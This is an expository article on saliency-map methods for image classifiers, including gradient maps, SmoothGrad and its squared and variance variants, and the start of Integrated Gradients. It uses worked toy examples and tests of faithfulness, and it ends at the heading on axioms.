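# Saliency Maps for Image Classifiers: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the Tests of Their Faithfulness

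## What a saliency map shows and what it means for one to be faithful

A saliency map is an array that gives each pixel of an image a score for its importance to one output of a model. Researchers call this scoring attribution. Software usually draws the map as a heatmap the size of the image, to show which parts of a photograph or scan mattered to an image classifier. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes such maps as widely used in medical imaging, where a bright patch over a lesion can lead people to conclude that the model found the lesion. That conclusion holds only if the model's output depends on the bright pixels, and a map can look right even when the output does not depend on them.

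### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters a classifier as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so it responds to a local pattern wherever it occurs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows most layers. It is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, the layers together could only compute a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

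The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. Either the logit or the probability can serve as the class score, and the choice affects what a map explains. The probability of "dog" rises if the logit for "dog" rises or the logit for "cat" falls. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits for this reason when generating images typical of a class, and took the gradient of the same class score for its saliency maps. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) preferred the probability because it depends on all the logits, and so bears on why the network chose this label over the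 others.

### The gradient map

The derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes and all the others stay fixed. If the derivative is 2, raising the pixel by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.002. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for every pixel, and the gradient map arranges them in the shape of the image.

Simonyan and colleagues arrived at it by way of a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a bias. There the size of a pixel's weight gives a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

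$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. The gradient $w$ acts as the weights, but only for this image, because it changes from one image to the next.

Nudging the pixels one at a time would take one run of the network per pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass. The image first goes forward through the network, and the computer stores the value at every unit. The backward pass starts from the chosen class score with a derivative of 1 and works towards the pixels, multiplying by the weights of each layer. At a ReLU, the gradient passes through if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass and becomes zero otherwise. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, four ReLUs receive the inputs 1, 0, −1 and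 −10, and the gradients arriving from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the 0.4 passes through. To make a saliency map, the computer carries the derivatives down to the pixels without adjusting the weights as it would in training.

### Sensitivity and contribution

People use a saliency map to show either how sensitive the classifier's score is to a tiny change in each pixel or how much each pixel contributed to the score the image received. In a linear model, an input's weight gives the sensitivity and its weight times its value gives the contribution, so the two can rank the inputs in opposite orders.

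Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with an investment example. A model predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The next dollar should go into the second investment, because its weight is almost ten times larger. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would contribute 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing methods of the two kinds separately.

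The gradient map measures sensitivity. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives a regression example in which the gradient was consistently close to 1 for three features with linear effects. Because the gradient stayed nearly the same from case to case, it could not show how much a feature moved a particular prediction.

A pixel's contribution has to be measured from a zero point, a value that counts as the pixel being absent. An investor can put in nothing, but a pixel has no obvious equivalent, so anyone who speaks of its contribution has chosen a zero point, perhaps without noticing. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates the problem by adding a constant to the input and adjusting the network's bias to cancel the shift. The original and adjusted networks have the same weights, predictions and gradients, but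 the product of weight and input differs because the input has changed.

### Saturation in a model of four tiles

A toy model small enough to work by hand brings out a further problem with the gradient. Its image consists of four tiles, a, b, c and d. A tile has the value 1 if shown and 0 if hidden; for taking derivatives, values in between stand for a half-faded tile. The class score is

$$\min(1,\; 0.6a + 0.6b + 0.1c)$$

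Tile d does not occur in the formula, so it has no effect on the score. When every tile is shown, the sum is 1.3, which the cap reduces to 1.

| Tiles shown | Sum | Score | Gradient for a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1.3 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a, b, d | 1.2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a, c, d | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0 |
| c, d | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0 |

The model's score depends mostly on tiles a and b, and hiding both drops it from 1 to 0.1. Yet the gradient map of the full image is blank, so a and b get the same value as the irrelevant tile d. The model can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − sum). With all tiles shown, the ReLU's input is 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. Because this is negative, the ReLU rule blocks the gradient from reaching the tiles.

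This is called saturation. A feature matters to the score, but a small change in it no longer moves the score, so its gradient is near zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, because when the gradient is zero the product is zero too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x alone produced the score. The example closest to the four-tile model is in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). It has two inputs and an output that stops rising once their sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either one to 0 also leaves the output unchanged, because the other is enough by itself. The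 four-tile model is a milder case, because hiding tile a alone lowers the score from 1 to 0.7.

Real networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, as its input changes in small steps from a reference image to a full photograph. The output for the correct class rises sharply early on, then flattens and barely changes near the full photograph, where the gradient map is computed.

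The third row of the table also shows how sensitivity differs from contribution. Tile b is hidden there and adds nothing to the score of 0.7, but its gradient is 0.6 because revealing it a little would raise the score.

### How the numbers become a picture

A gradient map of a colour photograph has three signed numbers per pixel, but a heatmap shows only one brightness, so converting one to the other requires several decisions.

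Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value in each colour channel and kept the largest of the three. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sums the channels and then takes the absolute value. A pixel with +0.5 in red, −0.5 in green and 0 in blue scores 0.5 under the maximum rule and may be among the brightest in the picture. The same pixel is black under the sum rule because its channels add up to 0.

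Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, so a positive gradient is evidence for the digit. On ImageNet, they got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest that the sign there depends on the surroundings, because a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one. But Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues warn that without the sign, maps from two very different networks can look alike.

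The brightness scale matters even more, because a few pixels usually have scores far above the rest. In one example from Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, a network labels a photograph "fireboat". If brightness is proportional to the score, the viewer sees roughly the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which hold 7.7% of the total attribution. Some water jets on the left light up, while the jets on the right and the boat itself stay dark. To cover 75% of the attribution, the display must include pixels that score 25 times less than the maximum. Their brightness is about 10 out of 255, too dark to tell from black. Capping scores at the 99th percentile, so that the top 1% of pixels appear equally bright, reduces the ratio to 5 and raises the brightness to about 50. In a retinal scan, the uncapped map left out many of the small haemorrhages that indicate disease, and clipping the extreme values of the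 same attributions made those haemorrhages visible.

Some methods also multiply the map by the image. This usually gives a sharper picture, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that the sharpness may come from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the map has none. The product is also 0 at every pixel coded as 0. If black is 0, the product never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly and the gradient there is large. If black is 1 and white is 0, the background vanishes instead. If the network's inputs have the average training image subtracted, as in the work of Simonyan and colleagues, pixels that match the average vanish. One good reason to multiply is that weight times input is the input's contribution in a linear model, but making the map look better is a poor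 reason.

### Faithful and plausible maps

Faithfulness is how accurately a map shows what the model's output depends on, whether or not that makes sense to a human. Plausibility is how well the map matches what a human would point to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to images. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the actual basis of the prediction.

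Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because people have drawn boxes around objects in many thousands of photographs. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge and missed in 46.4% of cases. The winner missed in 29.9%, but it had trained on location data and theirs had not. This is decent evidence that the maps tend to fall on objects, but little evidence that the network used those pixels. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) explain in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that annotations exist for a target's location but not for attribution, because the evidence a model relies on is internal and may lie outside the annotated region. If a network recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf under it, a faithful map highlights the leaf and gets a lower plausibility score as a result.

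The breast-scan experiments of Poolpol and colleagues show how much a map's plausibility to a person can differ from its faithfulness to the model. Most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases. But when the researchers removed the highlighted patches in order of importance, the area under the model's confidence curve ranged from 0.336 for the best of these methods to 0.447 for the worst. Lower is better, and removing patches in random order gave 0.512. The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 0.57, but a map should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one.

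A map can also be faithful to a model that relies on the wrong part of the image. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, therefore checks separately whether the classifier uses the lesion. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in score with the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the lesion matters no more to the score than random tissue, a map that highlights it is suspect, even if it looks convincing to a radiologist.

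Asking people to judge faithfulness directly does not work because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people do better work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

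Without a ground truth, a strange-looking map is hard to interpret because, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note, the fault may lie with the model or with the attribution method. Researchers can create a partial ground truth by controlling which parts of the input can influence the output, as *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) does. A map is then known to be wrong if it highlights a part that cannot influence the output, such as tile d in the four-tile model.

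But even knowing the whole formula does not determine the right scores for the other tiles. Hiding c from the full image leaves the output unchanged, while showing c alone adds 0.1, and either number could be taken as c's contribution. Hiding a or b alone lowers the output by 0.3, but hiding both lowers it by 0.9, so no single score per tile accounts for all three drops. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg would drop the yes-or-no verdict and ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

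Researchers estimate a saliency map's faithfulness by changing images and measuring the effect on the model, and their tests fall into five families. A subtractive test, or deletion, removes the highlighted pixels first and records how fast the score falls. An additive test, or insertion, starts from an empty or blurred image, restores the highlighted pixels first and records how fast the score rises. A perturbation test changes chosen or random sets of pixels and compares the change in score with the change the map predicts. A compactness test measures how small a highlighted region can be and still preserve the model's decision when kept, or change it when removed. A retraining test removes the highlighted pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures the loss in accuracy.

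## SmoothGrad: averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image

The gradient map of a photograph usually looks grainy, with bright pixels densest around the object but many others scattered across the background. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps. The averaged map looks much cleaner, but whether it is also more faithful depends on where the grain comes from. If the grain reflects something the model responds to, averaging it away could make the map worse.

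### Where the grain comes from

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, collected three explanations for the noise from earlier work and added their own. The model may really depend on the scattered pixels that the map highlights. The gradient may fluctuate over tiny distances, so that its value at one exact image is partly due to chance. The score may be saturated, which gives important pixels small gradients. Kim and colleagues proposed that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs and carry gradient back to irrelevant pixels.

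Kim and colleagues tested whether a gradient map can highlight useless pixels, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They covered the top left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixel values and trained a network on these images. The patch held no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed. The gradient maps were still non-zero on the patch, so they concluded that such maps can be misleading.

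That conclusion goes too far. A non-zero derivative on the patch means that the score responds to those pixels. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment to compare methods, they put the same patch in every image, so the training images could not teach the network to ignore changes in it. The experiment is better evidence that networks are sensitive to pixels that are useless for the task.

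Kim and colleagues base their case for the ReLU explanation on a second experiment. They outlined the object in 100 images and switched off activations in the network's intermediate layers, over the background in one test and over the object in another. Switching off the object's activations reduced the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class much more than switching off the background's. Yet background and object features seemed to activate at similar rates. Since a ReLU passes gradient back wherever its input was positive, background features that hardly affect the decision can still highlight background pixels in the saliency map. This evidence is limited because they judged the activation rates by eye and left the counting to future work.

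Smilkov and colleagues used one plot to show that the gradient fluctuates. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image and plotted the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line from the original to the noisy version. The two images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives varied widely, even compared with the largest derivative in the image. One pixel is weak evidence, but *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) also found that in ordinary feedforward networks, gradients at nearby inputs become less correlated as the network deepens. At 50 layers they are indistinguishable from white noise. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, keep some of the correlation.

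Saturation explains why important pixels are dark, but not why unimportant pixels are bright, which is the problem with grain. When the four-tile model is saturated, its gradient map is blank, with no grain. At most, saturation contributes to grain indirectly. If the important pixels go dim, a display that scales brightness to the largest remaining value will amplify whatever is left.

The best evidence that the grain reflects the function the network learned comes from *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025). A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and the paper compares otherwise identical networks trained with that corner rounded off to different degrees. Averaged over ten training runs per dataset, gradient maps varied more from pixel to pixel when the corner was sharper. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet,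 the paper's index of fine detail was 0.390 for a ReLU network and 0.202 for a rounded one.

Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore count SmoothGrad's smoothing as a loss of faithfulness. It lowered the index from 0.390 to 0.286 in the ReLU network, a difference they call an "explanation gap". In ResNet-50, a standard pretrained network, the gap was only 0.017. But this measure uses the plain gradient map as the ground truth, with a gap of zero by definition, so it cannot show whether the gradient was the right thing to report.

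The fluctuation explanation and the true-to-the-model explanation in fact agree that the score changes sharply over small distances. They disagree about whether those changes matter, and a score with a single pixel x shows what is at stake:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x)$$

The sine term never moves the score by more than 0.1 either way, but its slope varies between −5 and 5, so the gradient ranges from −4 to 6. At x = 0 the gradient is 6, which is correct for tiny changes, but raising x from 0 to 1 raises the score by only 0.97. A slope of 1 better describes the pixel's effect over its whole range.

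### The algorithm and its settings

SmoothGrad needs a noise level σ and a number of copies n. For each copy, the computer draws a separate random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it to the image. It then runs the network forwards and backwards to get that copy's gradient map. The SmoothGrad map is the mean of the n maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

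Here $M_c$ is the gradient map for class c. SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged and takes n times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

Smilkov and colleagues give the noise level as a share of the range of pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 255, noise of 10% has a standard deviation of 25.5. They tested the classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs and found that noise of 10% to 20% kept the maps sharp while preserving the structure of the image, although the best level varied from image to image. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies. It also still calls it uncertain whether the grain encodes real features of the model.

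The evidence for the method was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found that SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights lay on the object. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. They also took images containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog, and subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. In their examples, SmoothGrad separated the two objects better than the other methods. These comparisons are evidence of plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against, and left open whether the sharpening had some other cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

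### What the average estimates

Suppose that, instead of scoring the image x itself, one took the average score over all its noisy copies. Call this the smoothed score:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

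The right-hand side is the SmoothGrad map. The step holds even though a ReLU network's score has no derivative at its corners, because the score is continuous and random noise lands exactly on a corner with probability zero. SmoothGrad therefore estimates an ordinary gradient map of the smoothed score rather than the original score.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that, as the number of copies grows, a pixel's SmoothGrad value approaches the covariance between the pixel's noisy value and the score, divided by the noise variance σ². The value therefore measures whether the score tends to be higher in copies where the noise brightened that pixel. They used this result to show that SmoothGrad agrees in expectation with a form of LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the scores of altered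 inputs.

For the rippled score, averaging over noise multiplies the cosine by exp(−50²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, the factor is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, and the SmoothGrad value is 1 at every x. With σ = 0.01, the factor is 0.88, so most of the ripple remains. At x = 0, SmoothGrad then gives 5.4, compared with 6 for the plain gradient.

The derivation depends on averaging signed gradients. If the software displays absolute values, the result depends on whether it takes them before or after averaging. If it takes the absolute value of each copy's gradient first, the positive and negative slopes of the ripple no longer cancel, and the result is no longer the gradient of the smoothed score. For the rippled score with σ = 0.1, this gives about 3.2, while taking the absolute value after averaging gives 1.

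### The series analysis

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, deny that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They expand the gradient around the image as a Taylor series and average each term over the noise. The odd terms vanish because positive and negative noise are equally likely. For a single pixel, what remains is

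$$\hat{M}(x) \approx M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x) + \dots$$

plus a remainder. SmoothGrad is then the original gradient plus a series of higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues looked for a term in it that represents smoothing, found none, and concluded that Smilkov and colleagues had misdescribed their method.

The two accounts do not conflict, because the whole series is the smoothing. For the rippled score, each pair of derivatives multiplies the cosine by −2500, so the series becomes

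$$1 + 5\cos(50x)\left(1 - 1250\sigma^2 + \frac{(1250\sigma^2)^2}{2} - \dots\right)$$

The bracket is the expansion of exp(−1250σ²), the same factor as before. The smoothing appears only when the terms are added together. With σ = 0.1 the bracket begins 1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − 325.5, and its terms grow in size to about 30,000 before they shrink, but they cancel almost completely, so their sum is close to zero.

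The series also requires a score that can be differentiated many times, which is not true of a ReLU network's score. Seo and colleagues reply that a smooth function can approximate a network closely. In the four-tile model, every derivative at the full image is zero, so the series without its remainder predicts a SmoothGrad map of zero. The actual average is not zero, because some noisy copies fall below the cap, and the derivatives at the full image do not reflect the corner at the cap. The smoothed-score description handles both cases and is more useful.

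### Squared gradients and their variance

Two variants replace the mean with another summary of the same n maps. SmoothGrad-Squared squares every gradient before averaging. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies, pixel by pixel. Since a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, the three are linked:

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared} = (\text{SmoothGrad})^2 + \text{VarGrad}$$

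For the rippled score with σ = 0.1, VarGrad is about 12.5. SmoothGrad-Squared is about 13.5, of which the pixel's overall slope accounts for 1. Both mostly measure fluctuation. This can reverse a ranking. Add a second pixel y that contributes 3y to the score with no ripple:

| Pixel | Gradient at x = 0 | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, contributing x + 0.1 sin(50x) | 6 | 1 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
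| y, contributing 3y | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Over the full range from 0 to 1, y moves the score about three times as much as x does, and SmoothGrad ranks the two correctly. SmoothGrad-Squared puts x first, as the plain gradient does, and VarGrad gives y a value of zero. Seo and colleagues had noticed that the first derivative at the image does not appear in their series for VarGrad, which is why a constant slope contributes nothing to it.

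If a pixel matters a great deal but its gradient changes sign from copy to copy, the signed average can cancel to zero. Squaring the gradients before averaging them prevents this. In tests that retrain the classifier, the squared and variance versions do far better than SmoothGrad itself, so real networks evidently differ from this toy score in some important way.

### Choosing the noise level

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the noise level as the setting of a filter. Differentiation amplifies fine ripples in the score, because a ripple's slope grows with its frequency, while averaging over noise damps them. Together, the two operations emphasise a middle band of frequencies. For a ripple sin(kx), averaging the signed gradient over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the amplitude by k·exp(−k²σ²/2),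 which is greatest at k = 1/σ. Noise of 0.1 therefore emphasises frequencies around 10, and noise of 0.01 emphasises those around 100.

Changing σ changes which features of the model the map brings out. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour show SmoothGrad-Squared maps of ResNet-50 that differ visibly between noise levels, and prove that a pixel's attributions at different values of σ can contradict each other. They warn that people are tempted to adjust σ until the map shows what they expect, which would be tuning for plausibility. They propose choosing σ by how well the filter matches the classifier's mix of frequencies, or averaging the maps over many noise levels. Their formula for SmoothGrad-Squared should be treated with caution, because it predicts that heavy noise suppresses fine ripples in SmoothGrad-Squared too, whereas in the rippled score the ripple still contributes 12.5 at σ = 0.1.

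More noise makes maps more stable but moves them further from the original gradient. Agarwal and colleagues proved a limit on how much the SmoothGrad map can change when the image is slightly altered, and this limit shrinks in proportion as σ grows. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found the same trade-off between stability and fidelity on standard image datasets. By fidelity they mean closeness to the unsmoothed map, so their result does not show that the unsmoothed map explains the model better.

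Heavy noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, making them brighter than white or darker than black. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, drew 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a noise level of 20%. On average, 12.62% of the pixel values were out of range, and every photograph was affected. The network was never trained on such values, and averaging more copies does not help, because they contain the same share of them. Zhou and colleagues propose AdaptGrad, which sets each pixel's noise level according to its distance from the nearer end of the range, so pure black and white pixels receive no noise.

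### Choosing the number of copies

Averaging over $n$ copies leaves a sampling error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. For the rippled score with σ = 0.1, the gradients of individual copies have a standard deviation of √12.5, or about 3.5. An average over 50 copies therefore has a standard error of 0.5, while the true value is 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 1,250 copies.

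Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, give a formula that guarantees a chosen precision. If a pixel's gradient always lies in a range of width R, then to stay within t of the true average with probability 1 − δ it is enough to take

$$n = \frac{R^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

copies. The rippled gradient runs from −4 to 6, so R is 10, and staying within 0.5 with 95% probability takes 738 copies. The formula is cautious, and about 190 would do here. For a real network, R can grow with the size of the weights in every layer, so no single n suits all networks. Agarwal and colleagues derived a similar guarantee and found that far fewer copies were enough in practice, though they worked with synthetic data and with datasets from areas such as finance and online shopping.

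Fifty copies look sufficient because the heatmap's broad pattern is steady by then, though individual pixels may still be imprecise. Zhou and colleagues also saw the map of a dog photograph settle at around 50 to 70 copies. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, consider the usual small samples a poor approximation of the full average. Their alternative, SmoothDiff, breaks the averaging down across the network and applies it only at the nonlinear steps that cause the fluctuation. It is more than 100 times faster than sampling.

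### SmoothGrad in the four-tile model

The four-tile model has no ripples, and its gradient at the full image is zero because the sum of 1.3 is above the cap. Noise can reveal the tiles' influence only by pushing the sum below the cap.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every tile makes the sum vary around 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.1²), or 0.171. The cap is 0.3 below the mean, or 1.76 standard deviations, so the sum falls below the cap in 3.96% of copies. In those copies, the gradient is 0.6 for a and b, 0.1 for c and 0 for d. In the rest, it is zero for all four tiles.

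| Noise per tile | Copies below the cap | a and b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.145 | 0.024 | 0 |

SmoothGrad recovers the right order, with a and b well ahead of c, and c ahead of d, but the sizes of its values are of little use. At noise of 0.2, tile a's SmoothGrad value is only 0.024, although hiding the tile lowers the score by 0.3. Tiles range from 0 to 1, so the recommended noise of 10% to 20% runs from 0.1 to 0.2, and a's value differs by a factor of nearly 180 between those two levels.

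Sampling makes this worse. At noise of 0.2, an average of two copies in 50 fall below the cap, and about 13% of the time none do, so the map is blank. At 0.1 it is almost always blank. AdaptGrad would not help, because every tile of the full image is at the end of its range and would receive no noise. SmoothGrad can overcome saturation only when the noise moves some copies back below the point where the score levels off.

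### Smoothing the model during training

Another way to get smoother maps is to train the network so that its gradient fluctuates less. Smilkov and colleagues tried the simplest method, adding random noise to the training images. The resulting network gave cleaner gradient maps, and applying SmoothGrad to it gave the cleanest, again judged by eye. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) addresses a security problem, in which an attacker can completely change an image's explanation by altering the image very slightly. It proposes limiting how fast the model's gradient can change between neighbouring images.

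In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combine smoothing with adversarial training. They add a block after the network's first stage that blurs the feature maps, mixes their channels and adds the result to the unblurred maps. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the altered image. This makes the score less sensitive to small changes in the image.

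They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with blurring, each time using plain gradient maps:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Concentration of the map, CIFAR-10 (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability relative to the logits, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
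| Instability relative to the logits, Imagenette (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when the researchers added noise to the input. But the maps became less stable relative to how much the logits changed. Blurring restored some of this stability on Imagenette but hardly any on CIFAR-10, and the maps remained less stable by this measure than under ordinary training on both datasets. In a pixel-removal test of faithfulness, where higher scores are better, the blurred networks scored 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on Imagenette, compared with 0.20 and 0.13 for ordinary training.

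Those scores come from different classifiers, so they are not evidence that the maps explain the original one better. On Imagenette, the network with the cleaner maps misclassifies about a third of the images, compared with less than 4% for the ordinary network. Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for the adversarially trained networks with blurring, although the ordinary networks were more accurate on both datasets in the study.

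## Integrated Gradients: adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline image

The four-tile model is saturated when every tile is shown, so its gradient map is blank. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed Integrated Gradients to handle such flat regions. The method starts from a baseline, a reference image, often black, that represents the absence of content. It gradually changes the baseline into the input image and adds up the gradients at the steps in between.

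### The formula and the number of steps

Let x be the image, x′ the baseline and F the class score. The mixture γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline when α = 0 and the image when α = 1. If $g_i$ is the derivative of F with respect to pixel i, the attribution of that pixel is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the pixel travels. In practice a computer averages the gradient over m evenly spaced points:

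$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i\big(\gamma(k/m)\big)$$

Each point requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

The exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the computed attributions miss that total, m is too small and more steps are needed. Completeness holds because, by the chain rule, the score's rate of change along the path is the sum of every pixel's gradient times that pixel's total change from x′ to x. Integrating that rate gives the total change in score.

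In the four-tile model, let the baseline be the image with all tiles hidden. At point α on the path, every tile is shown to degree α, and the sum inside the formula is 1.3α. The sum reaches the cap at α = 1/1.3, or about 0.769. Until then the gradient is 0.6 for tiles a and b, 0.1 for c and 0 for d, and afterwards it is zero for every tile. Tile a therefore gets an attribution of 0.6/1.3, or about 0.4615.

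| Steps | a and b, each | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.456 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.988 |
| Exact integral | 0.4615 | 0.0769 | 0 | 1 |

The score rises from 0 to 1, so the check shows that 5 and 10 steps are too few. It can still miss errors in a photograph, because an attribution that is too high at one pixel may cancel one that is too low at another.

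Integrated Gradients recovers the tiles that the gradient map missed, but its values differ from the effect of hiding each tile alone. Tile a gets 0.4615, although hiding it alone lowers the score by 0.3, and tile c gets 0.0769, although hiding it alone doesn't change the score.

### The axioms

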